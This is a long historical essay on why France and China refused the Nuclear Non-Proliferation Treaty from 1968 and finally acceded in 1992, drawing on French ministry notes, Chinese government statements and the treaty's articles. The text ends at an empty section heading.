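# Why France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 after refusing it for over twenty years

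## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered the five nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and has been in force since 5 March 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which may keep their weapons but promise not to pass them on, and non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise never to acquire any. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, last reviewed in May 2025, puts the membership at 190 states, more than any other arms control agreement.

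The treaty recognises only five countries as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China. It counts any state that had made and exploded a nuclear device before a set date, rather than listing the countries by name. France and China already met this condition in 1968, so the treaty recognised both as nuclear powers while requiring almost every other country to renounce the bomb. Both governments still refused to join until 1992.

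The drafters had other countries in mind. A secret US Defense Department memorandum from 1963 listed eight countries that could probably build nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. West Germany mattered most to Moscow. *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, by the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999), quotes Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko telling the Soviet leadership in November 1969 that the treaty would have meaning only with West Germany in it. Washington and Moscow wrote most of the text. According to Timerbaev, French delegates took no part in the negotiations. Beijing had no seat at the United Nations, where Taiwan's government represented China until 1971.

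### What each class of member promised

Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes online, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". Each also promises not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Because this second promise covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, the five may still give each other technical assistance with their weapons, though they may not transfer finished weapons to each other.

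The article also left NATO's existing arrangements unchanged. The U.S. Department of State's history *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* records that American diplomats told their allies they interpreted the treaty as allowing the United States to keep its weapons on allied soil under its own control. They shared this interpretation with the Soviet Union, which did not challenge it.

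In Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states make the corresponding promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device.

Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon member to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whether bought or produced at home. Article III also bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the resulting material comes under safeguards.

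That export rule had a gap, which matters here because France and China both sold nuclear technology. If a country outside the treaty had one imported reactor and one home-built reactor, exporters could satisfy Article III as long as inspectors saw the imported reactor and its fuel, and the buyer could run the other uninspected. Full-scope safeguards would close the gap by requiring the buyer to put all its nuclear facilities under inspection before the seller delivered. Members urged this rule in 1975 at the first Review Conference, the meeting they hold every five years to assess the treaty. According to the State Department history, they could not agree in 1985 to make it a precondition of supply, and reached consensus on the need for it only in 1990. The IAEA was still applying item-by-item inspection in India, Israel and Pakistan in 2024.

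The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections on their own territory. During the negotiations, non-nuclear states complained that this would put their civil industries at a commercial disadvantage. In December 1967 the United States offered to open its own facilities, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain did the same. The resulting agreements are called voluntary offers, and *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a note by the British nuclear regulator ONR, still gives the commercial concern as the reason for them. Britain offers civil material and facilities, and the IAEA selects from among them. The French agreement took effect in September 1981. China joined the IAEA only in 1984, declared the next year that it would open some civil facilities, and had an agreement approved by the agency's board in September 1988. Both countries had therefore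 accepted this practice before they joined the treaty.

Under Article VI every member, nuclear or not, undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no warhead limits and no deadline, and lawyers disagree about how much it requires. The International Court of Justice held unanimously in 1996 that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them. *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) rejects that view as legally ill founded and defends a narrow reading based on the text and its negotiating history. The dispute came long after 1968, but it stems from the original negotiations, in which non-nuclear states asked for a commitment to reduce arsenals and got general language.

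The table sets out the position of a nuclear-weapon state that joins.

| Subject | What it owes | What it does not owe |
|---|---|---|
| Its own arsenal | Negotiations in good faith on disarmament (Article VI) | Any cap on numbers or types, any date for disarming, any halt to testing |
| Other countries' arsenals | No transfer of weapons to anyone, no help to non-nuclear-weapon states in getting them (Article I) | A refusal of technical help to another nuclear-weapon state |
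| Its civil nuclear industry | Nothing beyond what it volunteers | Compulsory IAEA inspections |
| Its nuclear exports | Safeguards on what it supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states (Article III) | Before the 1990s, full-scope safeguards in the buyer's country |
| Use of its weapons | No specific promise | A pledge not to use them first, or not to use them against non-nuclear states |

Security guarantees were disputed in 1968. Non-nuclear states wanted them, and the three nuclear powers backing the treaty put them in a Security Council resolution and separate declarations, outside the treaty text. The United States waited until 1978 to announce that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, with an exception for attacks carried out in alliance with a nuclear power.

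On paper, membership would have required little of France or China, and neither would have had to give up any warheads. France objected that the treaty divided the world into two classes and brought no real disarmament, and China objected that it was discriminatory.

### The cut-off date

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The American and Soviet drafters introduced this wording on 24 August 1967, after the cutoff had passed, so no government could rush a test to meet it. Without a cutoff, Timerbaev explains, a state that built a bomb after the treaty took effect might have gained nuclear-weapon status.

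France and China qualify as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they exploded their first devices before the cut-off of 1 January 1967, France on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964. India first exploded a device on 18 May 1974, so it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has tested or built since. It would have to give up its weapons and accept inspection of all its nuclear material.

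To count as a nuclear-weapon state, a country must also have both built and exploded a device. South Africa secretly built six devices but tested none. It dismantled them and joined in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Inheriting weapons does not qualify a country either. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and all three joined as non-nuclear-weapon states.

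The date is hard to change. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon member and every member then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so any one of these can block it.

The treaty gave France and China the status of nuclear-weapon states, which neither had asked for, and denied it to every state that tested after them. They held this status whether or not they joined. Article III requires safeguards only on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, so a treaty member could sell uranium to France without IAEA safeguards, even though France had not signed, while a sale to India required them. The status also did not expire, because Article IX lets a state join "at any time". France and China could therefore wait without losing it, so its appeal cannot by itself explain why they joined in 1992.

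### The exit clause and the 1995 deadline

Waiting had one disadvantage, which grew as 1995 approached. The first American and Soviet drafts provided for a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany objected, and Willy Brandt, then West German foreign minister, proposed a five-year renewal period in a letter to Washington in October 1967. The drafters agreed on a compromise in January 1968. Under Article X(2), members would meet twenty-five years after the treaty took effect and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. Timerbaev points out that members could not choose to let the treaty expire at that meeting. A fixed extension, however, could have set an end date.

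Only members could vote on extending the treaty in 1995. The U.S. Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) put membership at more than 150 in August 1992 and stated that the United States would seek indefinite extension. France and China joined the preparations at once. Burk's *US Hosted Dinner for NPT Nuclear Weapon States* (1992), an American arms control agency memo, describes a dinner on 23 September, seven weeks after the French accession, at which American, British and Russian officials briefed both countries on the plans for 1995.

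Article X(1) also allows any member, including the nuclear powers, to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The departing member must explain those events to the other members and to the Security Council.

### Signature, accession and three capitals

States could sign the treaty until it entered into force on 5 March 1970. A signatory became a member only after it ratified the treaty, which usually required approval at home, and deposited a formal document recording its consent. A state that had not signed by March 1970 could still join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as signing and ratifying, as France and China both did.

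Most modern treaties have one depositary, which receives the documents states submit to join. The NPT has three, the governments in London, Moscow and Washington. Timerbaev traces the arrangement to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, when some states, such as East Germany and the two Koreas, did not have diplomatic relations with every one of the three powers. With three depositaries, a government could submit its documents in whichever capital recognised it. American and Soviet negotiators agreed early on that France could also become a depositary if it wished to join.

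Because the treaty has three depositaries, one accession can have several dates. The British government's answer in Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, gives 9 March 1992 for China, while the American depositary's status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, gives 17 March, when the Chinese document reached Washington. The earlier date counts, because membership starts with the first valid deposit. Both sources give 3 August for France, but the entry in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993) adds that this date holds provided the London deposit was the effective one.

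An earlier Chinese membership also complicated China's accession. Taiwan's government had signed the treaty in Washington on 1 July 1968 as the Republic of China and ratified it in January 1970, before it took effect. In its accession document, Beijing declared both acts "illegal and null and void". The United States recognised Beijing in 1979 but still regards the authorities on Taiwan as bound by the treaty's obligations.

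### Timeline, 1958–1995

Sources conflict on the 1980 and 1990 Review Conferences. The Arms Control Association lists final documents for both, but Timerbaev, who had inside knowledge of the negotiations, reports that neither conference reached final agreement. The State Department history confirms this for 1980. The entries here follow Timerbaev.

- 17 October 1958: Ireland proposes the first UN resolution against the further spread of nuclear weapons.
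- 13 February 1960: France explodes its first nuclear device.
- 4 December 1961: The UN General Assembly unanimously calls for an agreement to stop the spread.
- 16 October 1964: China explodes its first nuclear device.
- 17 August 1965: The United States submits a first draft treaty; a Soviet draft follows in September.
- 1 January 1967: The cut-off date, fixed afterwards.
- 24 August 1967: The United States and the Soviet Union submit identical drafts.
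- 12 June 1968: The General Assembly endorses the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions; France abstains and promises to behave as members do.
- 1 July 1968: The treaty opens for signature, and 62 states sign.
- 5 March 1970: The treaty enters into force.
- 18 May 1974: India explodes a nuclear device.
- May 1975: The first Review Conference urges full-scope safeguards.
- September 1980: The second Review Conference ends without an agreed final document.
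- 12 September 1981: France's voluntary safeguards agreement takes effect.
- 1984: China joins the IAEA.
- September 1985: The third Review Conference agrees a final declaration.
- September 1988: The IAEA board approves China's voluntary safeguards agreement.
- 1990: The fourth Review Conference ends without a final declaration.
- 3 April 1991: The UN Security Council orders Iraq, a treaty member, to eliminate its secret nuclear weapons programme.
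- 10 July 1991: South Africa accedes.
- 29 December 1991: The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approves accession.
- 9 March 1992: China accedes.
- 3 August 1992: France accedes.
- 11 May 1995: The members extend the treaty indefinitely.

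## Why France refused the treaty in 1968

The French government decided against the treaty before a full text existed. In *French foreign policy in terms of atomic armaments*, a memorandum of 28 February 1967 to the foreign minister, Francis Perrin, a physicist and France's High Commissioner for Atomic Energy, wrote that the government had chosen not to sign "for reasons of general policy" (Perrin, 1967). The first joint American and Soviet draft came six months later, and agreement on inspections almost eleven months later. France therefore cannot have refused because of a particular clause, and the light terms that the final text offered to nuclear powers did not enter into the decision. In a conversation summarised in NonProArchive's *Pages 111-112 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), a French representative likewise said that the objection was to the principle of the treaty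 more than to its wording.

### The empty chair in Geneva

Governments discussed the treaty mainly in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. France had a seat but never used it. The United Nations recorded that every member except France took part in 1967, as in previous years. French writers call this the "empty chair" policy, as Diploweb's *France and disarmament from one century to another* does.

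In a note of 21 March 1963, the French Foreign Ministry (1963) favoured general disarmament in controlled stages and suggested starting with the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. It did not count an end to nuclear tests as disarmament, because the stocks of bombs and fissile material would stay as they were. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France refused to join it.

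The historian Georges-Henri Soutou (2011) gives a plainer reason for the 1963 refusal in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*. President Charles de Gaulle was putting an immense effort into the *force de frappe*, the French nuclear strike force, and France still needed to test in the open air. Both principle and interest gave France reason to refuse, so we cannot tell from the refusal alone which of them mattered.

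Soutou also names the strike force as the main reason for refusing the 1968 treaty, but that explanation fits this refusal less well, since the NPT limited neither tests nor warheads. His other reason, resentment at being denied American nuclear help, fits better, and he writes that it contributed to both refusals. The American McMahon Act of 1946 barred help with military uses of the atom to countries that did not yet have the bomb. Britain later got a cooperation agreement with Washington, while France got nothing comparable even after its first test in 1960.

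### The note of 3 April 1968

The French Foreign Ministry set out its case for refusing most fully in *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), an eighteen-page note dated 3 April. It sent the note to French embassies three weeks before the UN General Assembly took up the treaty. Most of the note is a history of the negotiations. The reasons for refusing fill only the last few paragraphs, but they depend on that history.

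The officials' account began in January 1946, when the General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission to control atomic energy and eliminate atomic weapons. The Cold War ended that effort, and the UN turned to partial measures. In their view, governments took up non-proliferation because they had failed at disarmament.

The officials then reviewed how the two superpowers had written the text. Washington and Moscow settled Articles I and II between themselves in the autumn of 1966 and never agreed to change them afterwards. In August 1967 Sweden proposed safeguards for all states, nuclear or not. The two co-chairmen, worried that the committee would take up inspections itself, asked members not to discuss the subject, then presented a finished Article III in January 1968. India and Sweden wanted the treaty's survival to depend on progress towards disarmament. The superpowers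 rejected this too and offered the general promise of Article VI. The ministry acknowledged that the other states had won concessions, including a 25-year term and a way for Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, to keep its role, but judged that none of them weakened the structure the superpowers had wanted.

The officials concluded from this that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their other differences, were working together to consolidate the existing world balance "under their dual control". They called this the most remarkable feature of the negotiation, and it was the main reason for French reservations. France would not take part in an arrangement that disarmed nobody, served the two greatest powers, and would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States".

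The ministry did not think the spread of nuclear weapons was desirable. But it held that the existing balance could not guarantee peace, that only nuclear disarmament could, and that only the nuclear powers could agree to disarm. By this reasoning, the treaty placed its obligations mainly on the wrong countries because, as the officials noted, the non-nuclear states would be practically the only ones to take on commitments.

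The reasoning had an obvious gap, because France itself had nuclear weapons and the officials proposed no French step towards giving them up. They ended by saying that France would let other governments make their own choice, on the understanding that the treaty would have no implications for France.

### What Perrin thought refusal would cost

Perrin had already taken the refusal as settled and told the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, what France would lose by it in practice.

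The first loss was recognition. Signing would give France unrestricted standing as a military nuclear power when it had only weapons of modest yield and, he thought, was still several years from a hydrogen bomb. (France exploded its first in 1968.) The other losses concerned supplies. The draft imposed no controls on nuclear powers, so if France signed, suppliers that sold it nuclear material for peaceful use only might gradually drop that condition. Canada would have no more reason to insist on controls over its uranium. If France stayed out, he worried most about plutonium. Phénix, a prototype breeder reactor, would need about a tonne of it in 1970–71, and because of delays at a French power reactor he expected a severe shortage until 1974. The supply of enriched uranium looked safe because of a thirty-year agreement between the United States and Euratom.

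The treaty's final text reduced this disadvantage, because its export rule did not require safeguards on sales to France even if France stayed outside. But when the government made its choice, its own chief atomic scientist was telling it that signing would bring material gains, and he listed none from refusing.

Perrin also argued that France had more to fear from new nuclear powers than the superpowers did, because each newcomer would reduce French prestige far more than American or Soviet prestige. He wrote that some French people would still be glad to see other countries get the bomb. A few felt this way simply because Washington opposed it, as it had opposed the French bomb, and others would see it as justifying France's decision to build one after the fact. He thought both attitudes ran against the national interest. The archive's English summary presents this as a remark about French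 opponents of the treaty, but Perrin was criticizing only people who welcomed proliferation. He did not say that the government was refusing the treaty because it welcomed proliferation.

The people Perrin had in mind did have a serious argument. Soutou describes how French strategists came to see nuclear weapons as stabilising and useful only for deterrence. Perrin accepted that more nuclear states might in theory push the superpowers towards disarmament, but he thought real disarmament was at least fifteen years away because a large and hostile China was building its arsenal. Until then, he thought, each new nuclear power would make war more likely.

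He therefore advised France not to show systematic hostility to the treaty or disparage it in public, and above all not to encourage the hesitation of countries such as West Germany that had yet to sign. France should also declare publicly, on its own account, that it would never transfer a nuclear weapon to a country without one or help such a country make one.

### West Germany

French officials knew, as Moscow did, that West Germany was the treaty's main target, and they put this first among the conclusions of their April note. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had said that Bonn would sign "whether it liked it or not". In a follow-up note in July, *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), French Foreign Ministry officials judged that West Germany could hardly avoid signing. Before it signed, Bonn wanted official confirmation that a united Europe could still have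 nuclear weapons, assurance of American nuclear protection even if NATO lapsed, and protection for Euratom's inspections.

West Germany had promised its Western allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory. The treaty would make this an obligation to the Soviet bloc as well. If Perrin is a guide, France wanted West Germany to remain without nuclear weapons as much as anyone did. West Germany already had a stronger economy and conventional army than France, and a German bomb would end France's leading position in the six-member European Community. It might also revive the Cold War and start a war in Europe that France could hardly stay out of.

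The treaty the superpowers offered in 1968 would bar Germany from having a bomb and let France keep its own, terms France had failed to get in the 1950s. Soutou explains that the European treaties of that decade rested on strict equality of rights, so France could block a German bomb only by giving up its own. The 1952 treaty for a European Defence Community, a planned common army, forbade any member to produce more than 500 grams of plutonium a year. A single bomb takes five to ten kilograms. That same year the French parliament approved a nuclear plan that aimed to produce more than fifty kilograms a year. Soutou considers this conflict one of the essential, and least known, reasons the French parliament rejected the defence treaty in August 1954. The inequality that the French foreign ministry condemned in the 1968 treaty made its terms for France possible.

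Washington seems to have suspected that France refused to sign because it knew it would benefit from the treaty anyway. Soutou finds this unconvincing. De Gaulle often said that West Germany could build a bomb if it chose to, with or without the treaty. And when Bonn accepted the treaty in principle at the end of 1966, de Gaulle saw that his project of a European defence independent of Washington was in trouble.

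That is a fair argument about de Gaulle's motives, but Soutou's account also contains evidence against it. In 1957 and 1958 France had made agreements with West Germany and Italy that would have given both some access to jointly produced nuclear weapons. De Gaulle's first foreign policy decision on returning to power in June 1958 was to stop the talks. He may have doubted that a treaty could keep Germany from getting nuclear weapons, but he did not want to help it get them.

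The evidence from Perrin and the foreign ministry shows that the government knew what it stood to gain from the treaty and knew that France did not have to sign to gain it. It does not establish what de Gaulle privately wanted.

### The veto France did not use

Besides staying out of the treaty, France could have used its veto as a permanent member of the Security Council to block the security guarantees for non-nuclear states. These guarantees rested on a Council resolution, later Resolution 255, under which the Council and its nuclear-armed members would have to act at once if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons.

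The French Foreign Ministry's lawyers objected to almost everything in the draft. In a note of 18 March, *Non-proliferation treaty* (1968), they objected that the UN Charter lets the Council act on a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but has no category of "threat of aggression". Adding one, they argued, amounted to amending the Charter without the proper procedure, and could be used to justify a preventive war. The draft also put nuclear-armed permanent members above the rest and favoured states that signed the treaty over those that did not. The lawyers thought it gave the non-nuclear states no new security, since the permanent members could still choose whether to act. If the Council adopted it, it would bind France even if France abstained.

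Eleven days later, in *Guarantees for non-nuclear-weapon States, Draft resolution of the Security Council* (1968), the French Foreign Ministry's political directorate considered whether France should veto the resolution. It also warned that once the Council had recognised a threat of nuclear aggression, any nuclear power in a dispute with a non-nuclear state risked being denounced as a potential aggressor. This would make no real difference to the superpowers but could cause trouble for a nuclear power whose conventional forces were too weak to protect it, by which the directorate almost certainly meant France and perhaps China. The officials thought the text openly anti-Chinese as well. They wrote that these objections would justify a negative attitude, and that France was all the freer to veto the resolution because it guaranteed nothing.

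They advised against a veto anyway. It would defeat a project whose intention, if not its content, most non-nuclear states supported. It would also force France to state its position on using nuclear weapons against countries that had none. Kosygin had proposed in 1966 that the nuclear powers renounce such use against non-nuclear members of the treaty with no nuclear weapons on their soil. The non-nuclear states were likely to raise the idea again, and France had no answer ready. Perrin had wanted France to make the promise because he thought it would lose nothing by doing so. He argued that France could still use tactical weapons against an invading army, and that threatening German cities deterred nobody because a strike on them would almost certainly bring the United States into the war against France. The directorate did not take up his suggestion and recommended abstaining, with a statement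 that France could not consider itself bound by anything that changed the Charter.

The Council adopted the resolution on 19 June 1968. *U.N. Resolution on Security Assurances for Parties to the Treaty* (1969) records ten votes in favour, none against and five abstentions.

A veto would not have stopped the treaty, which needed ratification by only the three depositaries and forty other states to take effect. But it would have removed what the sponsors were offering in exchange for signatures, and some undecided states might have used that as a reason to hold off signing. The officials decided against a veto because they feared the reaction of the non-nuclear states, and loyalty to the Americans was not among their reasons.

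### Bérard's pledge

France said nothing during more than six weeks of debate in New York. On 12 June, just before the General Assembly voted, the French representative, Armand Bérard, explained why France would abstain (UN General Assembly, 1968).

Bérard told the Assembly that the real problem was how to eliminate nuclear weapons, and that having the international community confirm the nuclear powers' monopoly could not solve it. The only answer was to stop making the weapons and destroy the stocks, which would take agreement among the nuclear powers and a real easing of tension between them. France would accept any step in this field that the others were ready to accept, he said, and if true disarmament came, it would be the first to rejoice at giving up weapons it had needed to defend itself independently. He added that by abstaining France neither condemned nor recommended the treaty.

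Bérard also said that France did not want nuclear weapons to spread. He pledged that although France would not sign the treaty, it would behave in this field "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it", in the translation of the July note. He said nobody should doubt this.

This is close to what Perrin had advised fifteen months earlier, though nothing in the two texts proves that one led to the other. It was a loose form of as-if compliance, as the term is used here. "In this field" plainly covered handing over weapons or helping others to build them. Bérard did not say whether it also covered Article III, which required safeguards on exports of reactors and fuel, and this mattered because France was an exporter. He set up no inspections and no procedure for withdrawing the promise. In a later report to the Senate, *projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération*,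 Cabanel (1992) read the pledge more broadly, as including a promise to adopt at home the measures that the treaty required. France's conduct in the 1970s and 1980s shows how far it kept the promise.

One of Bérard's supporting arguments is somewhat doubtful. He said that a country carrying the terrible responsibility of nuclear weapons would never think of sharing them. In October 1956 France had agreed to help Israel build a reactor and a plutonium plant, and Soutou traces the Israeli bomb to that decision. This does not strictly contradict Bérard, because France was not yet a nuclear power. But de Gaulle later ordered the cooperation to stop, and Soutou suspects that for a long time French officials did not really carry out the order, even after the French test of 1960 and a new agreement with Israel in 1961.

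The ministry was pleased with the speech's reception. In its July note, it wrote that nobody had reproached France during the debate, that many non-nuclear delegations agreed with some of the French arguments but did not dare make them, and that the nuclear powers had noted the pledge with satisfaction. The ministry was judging its own work, but the nuclear powers' satisfaction is easy to believe because the pledge gave the sponsors most of what they wanted from France.

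### A favoured state's complaint

France called the treaty discriminatory, although the discrimination was in its favour. The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state included France whether or not it signed, and the treaty would restrain West Germany, the neighbour France feared most. By staying outside, France lost some standing and possibly access to some plutonium, but it avoided the treaty's obligations.

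A better reply than the ministry's is that a rank granted by two superpowers, even a high one, is not independence. Soutou traces the link between the bomb and national independence to the 1950s, when leaders still haunted by the defeat of 1940 had to fight off repeated schemes that would have kept France from having the weapon. If France had built the bomb so as not to depend on Washington, it made little sense to accept a status that Washington and Moscow had drafted. On this view, the privilege the treaty offered France was one reason to refuse it.

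The reply explains why France refused to sign, but it does not justify the argument about discrimination, because the French papers mix two different complaints. One is that the two superpowers were arranging the world without consulting anyone else, and France did suffer from that. The other is that the treaty divided states into those with the bomb and those without, which favoured France. The first complaint appears in the April note, which refers to an arrangement for the benefit of the two greatest powers. The second appears in the conversation that NonProArchive summarises, where the French representative complained of a monopoly of the five, a group that included France.

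France's behaviour suggests that the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states was the less important of its two complaints. A government troubled by that division could have backed Sweden's proposal in Geneva for safeguards on all states, or the Indian and Swedish attempts to make the treaty depend on disarmament. France did neither, because it did not take part in the Geneva talks. Its position on safeguards was the opposite of Sweden's call for equal treatment. NonProArchive's *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023) summarises a telegram in which the French ambassador said that France would not object if other nuclear powers accepted IAEA inspection but would not accept it on its own facilities.

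De Gaulle objected to the treaty's inequality on principle. According to Soutou, he found it unacceptable given his idea of the international system, and also unrealistic, since nobody could stop a determined country from getting nuclear weapons in the long run. But France's wish not to be bound by anyone explains more of what it did. That wish fits the empty chair, the refusal of inspections, and the insistence that the treaty have no implications for France. It also fits the pledge, in which France accepted the same restraint as the treaty's members by its own decision.

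If this is right, the main obstacle was the treaty's joint American and Soviet sponsorship, and redrafting the text would not have persuaded France to join. Until June 1991, France's official position remained the one Bérard had stated.

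## Why China denounced the treaty

China responded to the treaty on 13 June 1968, the day after Bérard told the General Assembly why France would abstain. In a commentary, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the text a nuclear fraud that the United States and the Soviet Union had hatched together. It described the text as even worse than the "tripartite treaty" of five years earlier, the Moscow test ban, which France had also refused. China had worked out most of its case against the NPT while attacking that ban.

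### The test ban of 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators concluded the test ban in Moscow on 25 July 1963. Six days later Beijing denounced it and proposed an alternative. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* outlines the plan, under which every country would renounce nuclear weapons, destroy existing stocks and close the institutes that made them. As first steps, governments would dismantle their foreign military bases, bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad, set up nuclear-free zones and stop all tests, including underground ones. They would also neither import nor export nuclear weapons or the technical data for making them. On 2 August the premier, Zhou Enlai (1963), asked every government to support a world conference on the plan in his *Letter to All Government Heads*.

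The rule on imports and exports is close to what Articles I and II of the NPT later required. In 1963, therefore, China could accept a ban on passing on nuclear weapons, provided the nuclear powers gave up their own. The plan also suited China, which would have had to stop trying to build nuclear weapons but had none to surrender, while the United States would have lost its bases around China. Beijing can hardly have expected Washington to agree.

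China made the same case in private. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations and talked through their ambassadors in Warsaw. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) reports a three-hour meeting on 7 August, at which the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, argued that the ban let the United States go on making weapons and testing them underground while denying other countries the means to protect themselves. He asked how a few nuclear powers could decide matters that affected all humanity, and said that nobody could now settle a major international question without China. The American ambassador, John Cabot, found him more emotional than he had been for some time. Wang was speaking to an adversary under instructions, so he was not confiding in Cabot, but the meeting suggests that Beijing's complaint was not meant only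 for the public.

Wang also had a provocation from President John F. Kennedy to answer. On 1 August, Kennedy had told reporters that a nuclear-armed China could create a more dangerous situation than any since 1945 if its government was still Stalinist and bent on war and its neighbours were still weak.

China directed as much anger at Moscow as at Washington. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, but it withdrew its technicians and ended the aid after the two Communist parties quarrelled over doctrine and Moscow's wish for peaceful coexistence with the West. Then the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, joined Washington in a ban that China would have to defy to test a bomb in the atmosphere. Fan Jishe's chapter in Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016) quotes a Chinese government spokesman telling Moscow not to take on, in China's name,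 an obligation not to develop nuclear weapons. The CIA, which monitored Chinese broadcasts, observed that attacks on Khrushchev's "capitulation" grew more venomous after negotiators initialled the treaty.

In August Peking Radio accused the two powers of colluding to "bind China hand and foot". NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported the State Department's reply that this was propaganda. It was, but the charge had some basis. A declassified American analysis from the same period, published by the National Security Archive, predicted that Moscow would do whatever was politically and practically feasible to impede China's progress towards a bomb. The analysis does not prove a joint plan, but it shows that American officials believed Moscow shared their wish to keep China from getting one.

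On 20 August the Soviet government replied that China was not ready to make nuclear arms in any quantity, and that making two or three bombs would only exhaust its economy. According to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, it added that the Chinese leaders evidently did not care how nuclear weapons spread among capitalist countries. The Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, admitted that the first test was still several years off. But he told Japanese journalists that China would build the bomb even at the risk of losing its trousers, because otherwise it would become "a second-or third-class nation". TIME's *Red China Who Needs Pants*, which quotes him, likened his words to de Gaulle's. China thus wanted the bomb for status as well as defence.

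### The statement of 16 October 1964

China exploded its first nuclear device about a year after Chen's interview and published its reasons the same day in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964). The government blamed the United States, whose submarines were patrolling the Taiwan Strait and the Gulf of Tonkin with Polaris nuclear missiles. Washington was also about to give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons through the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet that was never built. The government wrote that China was "forced" to develop its own weapons. It called the test ban a "big fraud" and pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing it.

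The government then argued that one more nuclear power could bring abolition closer. It said that countries with a monopoly on the bomb are haughty and can blackmail others, but that once their opponents have it too, the blackmail loses much of its effect and a general ban becomes more likely. China's declared aim was therefore to break the monopoly in order to eliminate the weapons. The same reasoning could be used to justify any number of new nuclear powers, and the following year Chen Yi came close to accepting that conclusion.

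China also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or in any circumstances. It proposed that a world summit begin with a broader agreement, in which the nuclear powers and countries about to become nuclear powers would promise not to use the weapons against anyone. China argued that others could not believe countries with huge stocks wanted peace if they would not promise even that. The NPT failed this test because it contained no promise about the use of nuclear weapons.

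The no-first-use pledge is the hardest part of China's position to dismiss as self-interest, because China made it without waiting for other countries to do the same. But China gave up little by making it, since a country with a handful of bombs did not have much to gain by striking first at the United States, and nobody could verify the promise.

### The other government of China

France chose not to take its seat in Geneva, but Beijing had no seat there. The Nationalist government, which had moved to Taiwan after losing the civil war in 1949, held China's place in the United Nations, including its Security Council veto, until October 1971. In September 1965 Chen Yi complained that the UN had excluded China for sixteen years and described it as the tool of a few big powers, above all the United States (*Vice-Premier Chen Yi Answers Questions Put by Correspondents*, 1966). The General Assembly's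 endorsement therefore gave the treaty little authority in Beijing.

The rival government in Taipei also signed arms control treaties as "China". It signed the test ban on 23 August 1963, less than three weeks after the three powers, and ratified it the following May, according to UNODA. It signed the NPT on the day the treaty opened for signature. The NPT therefore had a member called China that had no nuclear weapons, while Beijing, which had exploded a bomb, stayed outside.

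Nothing suggests that Beijing would have signed the treaty if Taipei had not. The *People's Daily* commentator attacked it more than two weeks before Taipei signed and did not mention Taiwan. In any case, on 29 September 1972, within a year of taking over the UN seat, Beijing's foreign minister wrote to the Secretary-General that every signature and ratification by the "Chiang Kai-shek clique" (Chiang was the Nationalist leader) since 1 October 1949 was illegal, null and void, and that his government would study the treaties for itself. Beijing then stayed outside the NPT for almost twenty more years, so neither the missing seat nor Taipei's signature can have been the main obstacle. They do help to explain the tone of Beijing's statements in the 1960s, when governments that did not recognise it were writing rules meant to affect it.

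### The commentary of June 1968

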